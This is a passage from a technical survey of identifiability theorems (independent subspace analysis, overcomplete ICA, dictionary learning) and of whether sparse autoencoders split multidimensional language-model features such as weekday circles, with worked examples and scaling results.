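| Number of features | Their dimensions add up to that of the activation space | Many more atoms than dimensions | Dimensions may add up to far more than the activation space has |
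| Dependence allowed | None between subspaces, any kind within one | Any kind, if the combinations of active atoms vary enough | Any kind, if the subspaces are known |
| Sparsity | Not needed | Few atoms active at once | Few subspaces active at once, no limit within one |
| Sign of coefficients | Either | Zero or positive | Either |
| What the theorems recover | The subspaces and the position within each | The atoms and their coefficients | The active subspaces and the position within each, if the subspaces are known |
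| What stays ambiguous | Order, axes within each subspace, all axes within the Gaussian part | Order of the atoms, and their sign if coefficients can be negative | Order, axes within each subspace |

### What superposition does to the independence theorem

If three independent, non-Gaussian sources move an activation along three different directions in a plane, no pair of axes makes the activation's two coordinates independent, so ISA returns the whole plane as one unit. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the sources, and it can leave out at most one of them, because only one direction in the plane leaves that coordinate unchanged. At least one source therefore appears in both coordinates. If the coordinates were independent, that source would have to be Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, but none of the three is.

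The same argument works in $n$ dimensions whenever there are more than $n$ sources and any $n$ of their directions are linearly independent. If GPT-2 small stored thousands of independent features in this way, a perfect ISA algorithm would return a single 768-dimensional block. The theorem would still be true of the activations, but the result would be useless for separating the features.

It may still be possible to recover the directions without inverting the mixture. This problem is called overcomplete ICA, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) fully characterizes when it can be solved. An earlier theorem by Eriksson and Koivunen covers the case where no source is Gaussian. It shows that, for any number of sources, the distribution of the activations determines every column of the mixing matrix, up to order and scale, as long as no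 two columns lie on the same line.

A single Gaussian source makes things harder. It affects only the covariance, so a different direction $b$ can take the place of its true direction whenever changes in the variances of the other sources can make up the difference. Wang and Seigal prove that recovery is guaranteed exactly when the matrices $a_ja_j^\top$, built from the columns $a_j$, have no linear combination of the form $bb^\top$ for a new direction $b$. Three columns in a plane, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, already fail, because

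$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the matrix on the left is $bb^\top$ for $b=(1,2)$. For typical columns in 768 dimensions, recovery is guaranteed up to $768\times767/2=294{,}528$ sources and not beyond. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) has a similar ceiling of 295,296.

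Even a perfectly recovered mixing matrix does not determine which features are active in a given token. Wang and Seigal point out that the sources cannot be recovered when they outnumber the coordinates. With three sources in two dimensions, each activation is compatible with a line of values for $(s_1,s_2,s_3)$, and independence only makes some of those values more likely than others.

Even when a uniqueness theorem shows that the directions are identifiable, estimating them can take more data than is feasible. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mixes ten sources into two coordinates along directions spaced 18° apart, and assumes that only the rotation of the whole pattern is unknown. Estimating that one angle to within 4.5°, with 75% probability at every rotation, takes at least about 60 million observations, and the number needed grows exponentially with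 the number of sources. The data are non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.6 in every direction, but the pattern's symmetry removes all information about the angle from the fourth-order averages. This is an extreme case because it has only two dimensions and perfect symmetry, and directions in a 768-dimensional space have much more room.

All these results concern one-dimensional sources. No published theorem appears to extend them to independent subspaces whose total dimension exceeds that of the activation space. In 2007 Szabó and colleagues wrote that no general solution was known for the overcomplete version of a related problem, in which the sources also arrive with echoes. The closest result may be in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013), which proves uniqueness for certain decompositions of three-way arrays of numbers into sums of low-rank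 blocks. Signal-processing researchers use such decompositions to separate sources, but the result is not a theorem about ISA.

A subspace version would need more than irreducibility. Suppose a plane contains a uniform circle, and an independent source, uniform on an interval, is added along one direction in that plane. This gives a smeared ring whose outer edge is shaped like a running track. Two independent coordinates with limited ranges would give a parallelogram, so the smeared ring is irreducible. The same data can therefore be described as a plane plus a line or as a single plane, and both descriptions consist of irreducible, independent parts. With one-dimensional sources, the rule against two columns on the same line excludes such cases. A theorem about subspaces would need a similar rule, perhaps one against a subspace lying inside another.

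### Recovering a code from a known dictionary

Sparsity can pick out a single code for each activation, which independence cannot do. Suppose the dictionary is known and two different codes, each with at most $k$ active atoms, produce the same activation. Their difference is a non-zero code with at most $2k$ active atoms that produces zero. This is impossible if no $2k$ atoms are linearly dependent, so each activation has at most one such code. The argument does not use probability, so it holds however correlated the features are.

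It carries over to subspaces. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) proves that codes with at most $k$ active blocks are unique exactly when no non-zero code with at most $2k$ active blocks produces zero. This is hard to check for a large dictionary, so *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* assumes a simpler condition:

$$s<\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right)$$

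Here $s$ is the largest number of features active in one activation. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest $|u\cdot v|$ for unit vectors $u$ and $v$ from two different feature subspaces. It is 0 if all the subspaces are perpendicular to each other and 1 if two of them share a line.

The condition guarantees that a code with at most $s$ active blocks is unique. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, subtracting them would leave at most $2s$ nonzero vectors, each from a different subspace, that add up to zero. The other vectors would have to cancel the longest one. Each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of the longest vector's length, so $(2s-1)\mu$ would have to be at least 1, which the condition rules out. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (2009) shows that practical algorithms find the unique code under an equivalent condition when the axes within each block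 are perpendicular.

Treating each plane as one unit, rather than as two separate atoms, can allow more planes to be active at once. With $\mu=0.05$, the condition allows ten active planes, or 20 active coordinates. The standard guarantee for individual atoms with the same coherence covers at most ten atoms, enough for five planes.

These guarantees are conservative, and superposition limits them further. The Welch inequality, which Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) discuss in connection with SAEs in *Superposition Without Interference?*, sets a lower bound on $\mu$. Among 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms even in the best arrangement. SAEs of that size often use 40. Real dictionaries also have higher coherence than this minimum. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE for Google's Gemma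 2 2B, the atoms did not become nearly perpendicular without an explicit penalty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many codes with 40 active atoms may still be unique, although the guarantee doesn't prove it.

An SAE may also fail to find a code even when that code is unique. The recovery theorems allow any algorithm, but an SAE's encoder is a single linear map followed by ReLU or a similar step. Garg and colleagues show that roughly $k^2$ dimensions suffice for linear reading. This is close to the fewest possible for linear methods, though non-linear methods need far fewer. Adding an offset and an activation function to the linear map hardly helps.

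### Recovering the dictionary itself

An SAE has to learn its atoms as well as its codes, which is much harder than finding codes for known atoms. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2019) describes a classical theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein that gives conditions under which the data determine the dictionary and all the codes, up to order and scale. The theorem assumes that every activation uses at most $k$ atoms, where $k$ is less than half the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. It also assumes that every possible set of $k$ atoms occurs in at least $k+1$ suitably varied activations, and that no other $k$-dimensional subspace contains that many activations by chance.

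With 4,096 atoms and $k=40$, there are about $3\times10^{96}$ sets of $k$ atoms to observe. Cohen and Gillis reduce the required number of samples to the order of $r^3/(r-k)^2$ for a dictionary of $r$ atoms, but their proof needs noiseless data and no more atoms than dimensions. SAEs have noise, overcomplete dictionaries and non-negative coefficients, all of which Cohen and Gillis leave for later work.

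Several recent papers address SAEs directly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identified even when they outnumber the dimensions. If the number of features is unknown, the data determine the smallest set that explains them. The proof's conditions include a limit on the number of features in each data point and a form of near-perpendicularity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs shrink some features and lose others at ordinary sparsity levels. It proves that the SAE solution is unique and recovers every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has just one active feature.

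The result closest to practice comes from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026). The paper requires only that two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data agree, whether or not their atoms correspond to anything in the network. It first shows that agreeing on the dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs.

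Their positive theorem has four conditions:

- Reconstruction error is low on essentially all inputs.
- For any two activations that occur in the data, the atoms active in either one are close enough to perpendicular that they roughly preserve the length of a code.
- The combinations of active atoms are rich enough. For example, any given atom is sometimes the only one that two activations share.
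- For each combination that occurs, the coefficients vary freely over some region.

Under these conditions the two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign, and any remaining difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The second condition is much weaker than the classical ones because it applies only to combinations of atoms that actually occur.

Nelson and colleagues also trained pairs of SAEs and matched their atoms. On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions, the matched atoms of standard SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. Allowing negative coefficients raised it to 0.94, and also adding a penalty on overlapping atoms and a more powerful encoder raised it to 0.999. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the corresponding figures were 0.81, 0.87 and 0.80. They attribute the last result to optimisation, since the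 more powerful encoder reconstructed the activations best. Another possible reason is that the synthetic data was built from sparse one-dimensional features, while Pythia's activations may not be.

A two-dimensional feature violates the assumptions. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle, and an SAE that allows negative coefficients represents it with two atoms. Both atoms are active at almost every position, so the richness condition fails because one almost never occurs without the other. The condition should fail here, since any rotated pair of atoms in the same plane would represent the feature equally well.

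If seven atoms cover the circle, one for each weekday, the spark is at most 3, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The classical theorem then allows only one active atom in the entire activation. Even for a one-dimensional feature, a standard SAE needs two opposite atoms if the feature takes both positive and negative values. This lowers the spark to 2, and the theorem then doesn't apply even when only one atom is active. The dictionary theorems therefore don't support treating the seven weekday atoms as the network's true units.

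### Separable features and mixtures

Engels and colleagues define irreducible features in a way that borrows from both traditions. Take a feature $f$ with several coordinates, and consider only the inputs on which it is active. Rotate and shift the coordinates and divide them into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is separable if some choice makes $a$ and $b$ independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. It is a mixture if some choice gives

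$$p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b),\qquad 0<w<1$$

where $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero, and the two parts of the distribution do not overlap. In other words, a fraction $w$ of the distribution lies in a flat set of lower dimension, such as a line in a plane, and the rest lies outside it. A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture.

Real activations never satisfy such definitions perfectly, so Engels and colleagues soften both. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations:

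$$S(f)=\min I(a;b)$$

It is zero for a separable feature. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of the distribution that fits into a narrow band:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\;P\Bigl(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Bigr)$$

A high value suggests a mixture. For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues estimate the first index by trying 1,000 rotation angles and counting points on a 40-by-40 grid. They estimate the second by gradient descent with $\epsilon=0.1$.

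The multidimensional superposition hypothesis is that a network's activation is the sum of a few active features out of many. In this hypothesis, each feature is irreducible and low-dimensional, and the features' subspaces are all nearly perpendicular to one another, meaning that the coherence $\mu$ is below some small bound. Engels and colleagues do not prove that data would determine such a decomposition. They do prove that a space can still hold exponentially many such features, although the number they can guarantee falls quickly as the features gain dimensions.

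Separability resembles ISA-reducibility, but Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts, whereas ISA allows any invertible linear map. A uniform distribution over a slanted parallelogram is therefore reducible under ISA, because a linear map can turn it into a square, but it is not separable, because no rotation makes its coordinates independent.

The other difference is that Engels and colleagues look only at inputs on which the feature is active. Suppose latitude and longitude are independent among place names, which make up 2% of tokens. Engels and colleagues count this feature as separable. Over all tokens, however, each coordinate is zero 98% of the time, always together with the other. If they were independent, both would be zero only 96% of the time. No choice of axes makes them independent, so ISA keeps the plane whole. Similarly, ISA splits the four seasons from the previous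 section into two lines if every activation carries a season, but not if most carry none. In that case the centre of the circle is a fifth point, and five points can form the grid that independence requires only if they lie on a line.

Being active together is a mild form of dependence, and ICA can sometimes work despite it. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that independence can be weakened to pairwise mean independence, but no further. Pairwise mean independence means that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. Latitude and longitude meet this condition when measured from their averages. An ICA method based on it might therefore separate latitude and longitude, which ISA merges, but only without superposition.

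### Three dog breeds

Engels and colleagues mention a dog's breed as a feature that might be a mixture, and this example shows how the two traditions differ. Suppose a network has three perpendicular directions, one each for poodles, beagles and huskies. Each token about a dog adds a vector of length one along exactly one of these directions, and other tokens add nothing.

ISA keeps all three breed directions together in one irreducible three-dimensional block. If "poodle" and "beagle" were independent, some tokens would be about both, but none are. Choosing different axes doesn't produce independent parts either. The feature takes four values, zero and the three breed vectors, which are the corners of a tetrahedron. Independent parts would arrange these four points in a two-by-two grid, which would lie in a plane, unlike the corners of a tetrahedron. Among tokens about dogs, the three remaining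 points form a triangle, which is also irreducible.

The mixture test splits the same feature. Let $b$ be the husky coordinate and $a$ the poodle and beagle coordinates. If the breeds are equally common, two thirds of the dog tokens are poodles or beagles and lie in the plane $b = 0$, while the huskies lie outside it. Applying the test again separates poodles from beagles.

An SAE also splits it. Its atoms have length one, so the coefficients needed to reproduce a vector exactly cannot add up to less than the vector's length. With one atom per breed, a single active atom reaches this minimum. A block-sparse model could split it or keep it whole, because one three-dimensional block and three one-dimensional blocks both leave only one block active at a time. The result would depend on the block size the researcher chose.

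ISA groups the breeds into one subspace because their mutual exclusion in the data is a form of statistical dependence, while the mixture test and the SAE separate them because of that same mutual exclusion.

### Seven isolated weekdays

The weekday circle is the best-known example of an irreducible feature, but Engels and colleagues observe that the days in their plots sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. If the days are equally common, a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the distribution and the rest lies off it, so the feature satisfies the formula in the strict definition of a mixture with $w=2/7$. If the strength of the feature varies, each day is spread along a ray from the centre, and the line through Monday's ray contains one seventh of the distribution and no other day. Seven isolated weekdays are therefore a mixture in the strict sense,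 and one can separate out the days one at a time, much as an SAE does.

Engels and colleagues also explain the definition in words, writing that $a$ and $b$ "cannot be active at the same time", which leads to a different result. This version requires every point to lie on one of two perpendicular lines. Two lines meet a circle in at most four points, so the seven days on the circle fail this version and count as irreducible. The three breeds satisfy both versions.

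Noise causes the opposite problem for the formula. If the activations contain even slight noise in every direction, no part of the distribution lies exactly in a lower-dimensional set. The weekdays then no longer qualify as a mixture under the formula, but neither do the breeds.

The softened index avoids this all-or-nothing behaviour. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and equally common values, the best band contains two of the three breeds, giving an index of 0.67, and two of the seven weekdays, giving 0.29. The index for a continuous uniform circle is 0.22, so weekdays are much closer to a continuous circle than to breeds. A small amount of noise hardly changes these figures. They fit the remark by Engels and colleagues that their definition does not require continuity, but that continuity would lower the index.

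For noiseless points, the separability index is zero for the four seasons, 0.92 bits for the three breeds and 1.95 bits for the seven weekdays. The breeds score well above zero because the index, like ISA, treats mutually exclusive features as dependent. Only the mixture index gives a reason to split the breeds.

However, a softened index needs a cut-off, and Engels and colleagues concede that the resulting "degree" of reducibility may be subjective. The index also depends on how often each day appears in the text. A band can always pass through the two most common days, so if Saturday and Sunday made up 70% of the day-of-the-week tokens, the mixture index would be at least 0.7. The days would then look more like a mixture than the three breeds do, even though the heptagon had not changed.

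### Disagreements about data and about definitions

Some of these disagreements are about what networks contain, and measurements can settle them. They include whether latitude and longitude are independent among place names, whether a model places anything between Monday and Tuesday, how many features are active at once, and how many dimensions a feature uses. Three breeds on three perpendicular directions are compatible with the dictionary theorems, but seven weekdays in one plane are not, regardless of what we call a unit.

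The other differences would remain even if everyone had the full distribution of activations, because they depend on what a unit is for. They concern whether mutually exclusive values belong in the same unit or in separate ones, whether to count tokens where the feature is absent, and whether to allow every linear change of coordinates or only rotations.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues describe an alternative definition based on what the network computes. Given a set of prompts and a way of reading off the model's answer, they look for the smallest subspace where replacing its contents with those from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. They did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires choosing prompts in advance, which rules out an unsupervised search.

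It would also make the unit depend on the task. If the model has to name a dog's breed, the unit must include at least the plane containing the triangle of breeds, since no single direction captures all the differences between them. If the model only has to decide whether the dog is a poodle, one direction may be enough.

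## Mathematical results on splitting a multidimensional feature

Suppose a network stores a feature that spans a plane and can take any position on a circle in that plane. The number of atoms an SAE needs to describe the feature depends mostly on how many atoms can be active at once.

### Covering a circle with lines

Suppose each point on a unit circle centered at the origin must be reconstructed using one atom with a positive or negative coefficient. Each atom spans a line through the origin, and its best reconstruction of a point at angle $\varphi$ from that line has error $\sin\varphi$. With $N$ evenly spaced lines, the points farthest from any line are at an angle of $\pi/(2N)$ from the nearest one, so the largest error is $\sin(\pi/(2N))$. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 16 atoms, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 158. Each further tenfold reduction in error takes about ten times as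 many atoms.

In an ordinary SAE the coefficients can't be negative, so each atom covers a ray instead of a line, and the two numbers become 32 and 315.

If two atoms can be active at once, a dictionary of two or three atoms can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. Two atoms are enough if their coefficients can be negative and they point along different lines. If coefficients must be non-negative, two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so the dictionary needs a third. Three atoms spaced 120° apart are enough, because every point on the circle then lies in the wedge between two of them.

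An SAE has to split a circular feature only if it can't use two active atoms to represent it. An SAE that keeps the 40 largest coefficients can easily use two, although other features in the same activation also need some of those 40. A continuous circle is also harder to cover than the seven isolated weekdays, which need only one atom each.

### The covering theorem

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi extend this count to higher dimensions. They consider a feature with a $d$-dimensional subspace, look only at its values of length $t$, and assume no noise and no other active features. Let $N$ be the smallest number of atoms for which every such value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. If $k<d$, then

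$$N\ \ge\ C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If $k\ge d$, a basis of $d$ atoms gives zero error.

For the circle, $d=2$ and $k=1$, so the exponent is 1, which matches the increase from 16 lines to 158. For a feature that fills six dimensions, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100,000 with one active atom, 100 with two, 10 with three and 1.6 with five.

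The proof compares areas on a sphere. The points within $\varepsilon$ of the span of $k$ atoms form a band around it, whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose the active atoms, and together their bands must cover a region of fixed size. Therefore $N^k(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$ is at least some constant, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound. Atoms that point partly out of the subspace don't help, because projecting them into it only brings their span closer to the feature.

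The bound's richness assumption is that the feature takes every direction in its subspace within some angle $\rho$ of a central direction, and that $\varepsilon$ is less than $t\sin\rho$. A continuous circle meets this condition, but seven weekdays do not, and neither does the character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found, even though it twists through about six dimensions. A curve of length $\ell$ needs only about $\ell/2\varepsilon$ lines, however many dimensions it passes through, so reducing the error tenfold requires ten times as many atoms rather than 100,000 times as many. The steep exponents apply to features that vary freely in all their dimensions, whereas the best-known examples in language models are circles and other curves.

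Dalili and Mahdavi also compared the case $k=1$ with GPT-2's representation of temporal words. Ten dimensions hold 90% of the variance in this representation, which gives an exponent of nine, so halving the error should take at least 512 times as many atoms. The largest error did fall slowly as they made more of an SAE's temporal atoms available. They fitted the height of the predicted curve to the data, so the comparison tests only its slope.

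The exponent predates SAEs. In *Sparse Linear Representation*, Jeong and Kim (2009) present a lower bound that they credit mainly to Fletcher and co-authors. Solving it for the dictionary size gives the exponent $(n-k)/k$ for signals of dimension $n$. Jeong and Kim prove that the bound is tight when the dictionary grows exponentially with $n$. With a good dictionary of that size, every signal is close to a combination of a few atoms, whatever its structure. A sparse and accurate reconstruction from a huge dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the data consist of one-dimensional features.

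Dalili and Mahdavi's extension to superposition replaces $\varepsilon$ in the bound with

$$\varepsilon+\eta+\mu s t$$

where $\eta$ limits the noise, $s$ and $\mu$ are the number of active features and their coherence, as in the previous section, and no feature is longer than $t$. The uniqueness condition given there must hold, and the new error must still be below $t\sin\rho$.

This version is much weaker. With $\mu=0.05$ and ten active features, the last term alone is half of $t$, so $t/\varepsilon$ is at most 2, however accurate the reconstruction is. The extension also requires the whole activation to use fewer than $d$ atoms. An SAE with 40 active atoms meets this requirement only for a feature of more than 40 dimensions. The theorem explains why a very low limit on active atoms causes splitting, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs have to split a plane.

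### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours extra atoms

An SAE may still prefer to split a feature when it has a basis and enough active atoms to use it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a result of this kind for the usual sparsity penalty, known as the $\ell_1$ penalty. For a fixed dictionary $D$, they give each activation $h$ the code $a$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|h-Da\|^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$$

and average this minimum over values of the feature spread uniformly over a sphere of radius $t$, which in a plane is a circle.

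Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be perpendicular atoms, and let $h=(h_1,h_2)$ be a point whose coordinates are both larger than $\lambda$. Without a penalty, the best coefficients are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the error is zero. With the penalty, lowering a coefficient reduces the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit, while the squared reconstruction error grows slowly at first. These two rates are equal when each coefficient is too small by exactly $\lambda$, which leaves a residual of $(\lambda,\lambda)$.

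Now add a third atom, $w=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. It lies in the same plane, so it adds nothing to what the dictionary can express, but it points straight along the residual. Giving it a coefficient $c$ while keeping the other two fixed changes the loss by

$$\tfrac12c^2-\sqrt2\,\lambda c+\lambda c=\tfrac12c^2-(\sqrt2-1)\lambda c$$

The first two terms are the change in reconstruction error, and the third is the penalty on the new coefficient. The total is negative for small positive $c$, and the best choice, $c=(\sqrt2-1)\lambda$, lowers the loss by about $0.086\lambda^2$. The new atom's coefficient can stay at zero wherever the atom does not help, so the average loss falls.

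Any other atom in the plane also works unless it points along $\pm e_1$ or $\pm e_2$, because the coordinate magnitudes of a unit vector off the axes add up to more than 1. In $d$ dimensions, the argument holds whenever $\lambda<t/\sqrt d$.

The gain is larger than in the proof because the proof keeps the first two coefficients fixed. With $t=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and a point in the direction of $w$, the best code on two atoms has a loss of 0.131. Using only $w$ lowers the loss by 28%, to 0.095. Most of the gain comes from a smaller penalty, since one coefficient of 0.9 replaces two that add up to 1.21.

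Because a larger dictionary could have an unfair advantage, Dalili and Mahdavi also compare dictionaries of the same size. If a dictionary consists of a basis and some duplicates of its atoms, any small rotation of one duplicate towards the diagonal lowers the loss, so the dictionary is not a local minimum.

The argument depends on shrinkage, so it does not apply to a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and has no $\ell_1$ term. If $k$ allows two active atoms, the basis reproduces every point on the circle exactly, so a third atom cannot reduce the reconstruction error.

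The result also assumes the best possible code for every activation. An SAE's encoder computes its codes in one pass and usually does worse, so the average in the theorem is only a lower bound on the loss of a trained SAE. Lowering that bound doesn't guarantee that training gets any closer to it. The theorem also considers one feature in isolation, so it leaves out the possibility that a spare atom would reduce the loss more by representing a different feature than by splitting this one.

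Changing what the penalty measures can remove the preference for splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi analyse their own block-sparse model on the same single feature, with one block active at a time and a penalty on the nuclear norm of each block's reconstruction map (the sum of its singular values). Even a small part of the sphere varies in all $d$ directions, so a second block would incur the penalty for all of them again. They prove that if the blocks are large enough and the penalty is below a stated limit, every global minimum assigns almost all values of the feature to a single block that spans exactly the feature's subspace. They do not prove this for activations in which several features overlap.

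### When a compact group is enough

Bhalla and colleagues ask when an SAE captures a manifold that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace. By their definition, the SAE captures the manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed set of at most $k$ atoms, with the coefficients the SAE assigns to them, reconstructs every point of the manifold to within $\varepsilon$.

Their subspace recovery theorem has three main conditions. Some $k$ atoms in the dictionary must span exactly the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction error must be small, and the dictionary must satisfy

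$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

where $\mu$ is now the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. An idealised sparse decoder then captures the manifold with an error of the same order as the reconstruction error. The inequality is the uniqueness condition from the previous section, rearranged and applied to atoms instead of subspaces. A plane requires $\mu<1/3$, and a six-dimensional subspace requires $\mu<1/11$.

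The proof compares the actual code with one that uses only the $k$ chosen atoms. Both nearly reproduce the same point, so the difference between the two codes reconstructs a point near zero. If the atoms are far enough apart, this difference can put only a little weight on atoms outside the chosen set. The bound on that weight is divided by $1-(2k-1)\mu$, so the guarantee weakens as $\mu$ approaches $1/(2k-1)$.

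The condition on $\mu$ rules out splitting. Among any three lines in a plane, two are at most 60° apart, so the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.5. A dictionary with $\mu<1/3$ can therefore have at most two atoms in the plane, and the theorem assumes that it has exactly two. The theorem guarantees that the codes will use a compact group if the dictionary contains one and has no other atoms that come close to competing with it. It does not show that training produces such a dictionary, and the $\ell_1$ result gives a reason to doubt that it does.

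The theorem also relies on a better encoder than an SAE has. The idealised decoder uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom that best matches what remains of the activation and then refits all the coefficients, allowing negative ones. With non-negative coefficients, a circle around the origin needs at least three atoms, so by the strict definition an ordinary SAE can't capture it at high precision. Two atoms are enough if the circle lies to one side of the origin, inside the wedge between them.

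When an SAE uses more atoms than the subspace has dimensions, different atoms can activate on different regions of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms, shattering and dilution. In shattering, the regions hardly overlap, and each point activates one atom or very few. In dilution, each point activates a small group of atoms, and these groups overlap and change gradually along the manifold. No compact group accounts for the whole manifold.

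| | Atoms used for the manifold | Active at one point | Couplings between atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | The same group everywhere | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | One or very few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | A group that changes along the manifold | Mixed |

The couplings come from an Ising model, a model from physics that Bhalla and colleagues fit to the on-off pattern of the atoms. A coupling is positive if two atoms are active together more often than the rest of the pattern explains, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The average sign over all pairs in a group lies between $-1$ and $1$, and a researcher has to choose the cut-offs.

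Two signed atoms that span the circle's plane count as capture. The 158 lines, used one at a time, count as shattering, and so do seven weekday atoms. Thirty-two rays would count as dilution if five or six neighbours were active at each position. The four atoms $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$ from the first section fit none of the categories well, because the group is small but opposite atoms are never active together.

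Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the most difficult case, because neither consistent co-activation nor consistent exclusion shows which atoms belong together. They place the SAEs they trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B in this category.

### Competition for atoms

A real dictionary has to cover many features, and an atom used to refine one circle is unavailable for a feature the SAE does not yet represent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as dividing $N$ atoms among features. They assume the features' subspaces are perpendicular and each atom serves only one feature. The $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $n_i$ atoms reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, extra atoms keep reducing the loss slightly even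 after the feature has many.

In the best allocation, one more atom would be equally useful for every feature that already has some. This gives

$$n_i\ \propto\ i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta>\alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, the most common features take up a fixed share of the atoms as $N$ grows, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features.

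A single manifold can cause an SAE to find far fewer features than it has atoms. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features when $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime. To estimate $\beta$, they trained small SAEs on synthetic spheres. On a circle, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of atoms, then levelled off. That fits a simple calculation. If $N$ evenly spaced rays reproduce the unit circle exactly, the smallest possible coefficients add up to $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$ on average, which is 1.27 for four rays, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Adding more rays barely lowers the sum. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 atoms, with $\beta$ around 0.05.

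All these points had the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped improving at about $2d$ atoms. These atoms probably form a basis, with one positive and one negative atom per dimension. They call this perhaps their most important observation, and it is their strongest argument against runaway splitting.

With ideal codes, extra atoms would still lower the $\ell_1$ loss for points of any length above $\lambda\sqrt d$, so the plateau probably comes from the encoder. An atom with a ReLU is active only on one side of a straight boundary. A boundary that cuts off a 36° arc of a circle of radius 1 cuts off 123° at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.9. Narrow tiles therefore work only if the feature's strength is nearly constant. If this explanation is right, a better encoder could cause more splitting.

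Michaud and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They ranked the atoms by how often they fire and found that frequency fell with rank at slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$ on logarithmic axes, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and point to the harmless regime. They also warn that splitting distorts the frequencies, so neither reading is conclusive.

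They then looked for heavily tiled manifolds, which should leave many atoms with a near-twin, another atom pointing in almost the same direction. Few atoms in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined had one. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one they inspected, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in over 250 million tokens. An SAE trained on the vision model InceptionV1 had more near-twins, but these could be duplicates, which the $\ell_1$ penalty does little to discourage.

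This test can only detect extreme splitting. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14°, so a circle would need about 26 atoms for the test to detect it, and neighbouring weekday atoms have a cosine of only 0.62. Using a looser criterion, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of related atoms in published SAEs. The median cluster had 1.67 atoms per dimension in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. This shows some redundancy, but far fewer atoms than the covering theorem gives when only one atom is active.

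### What splitting loses

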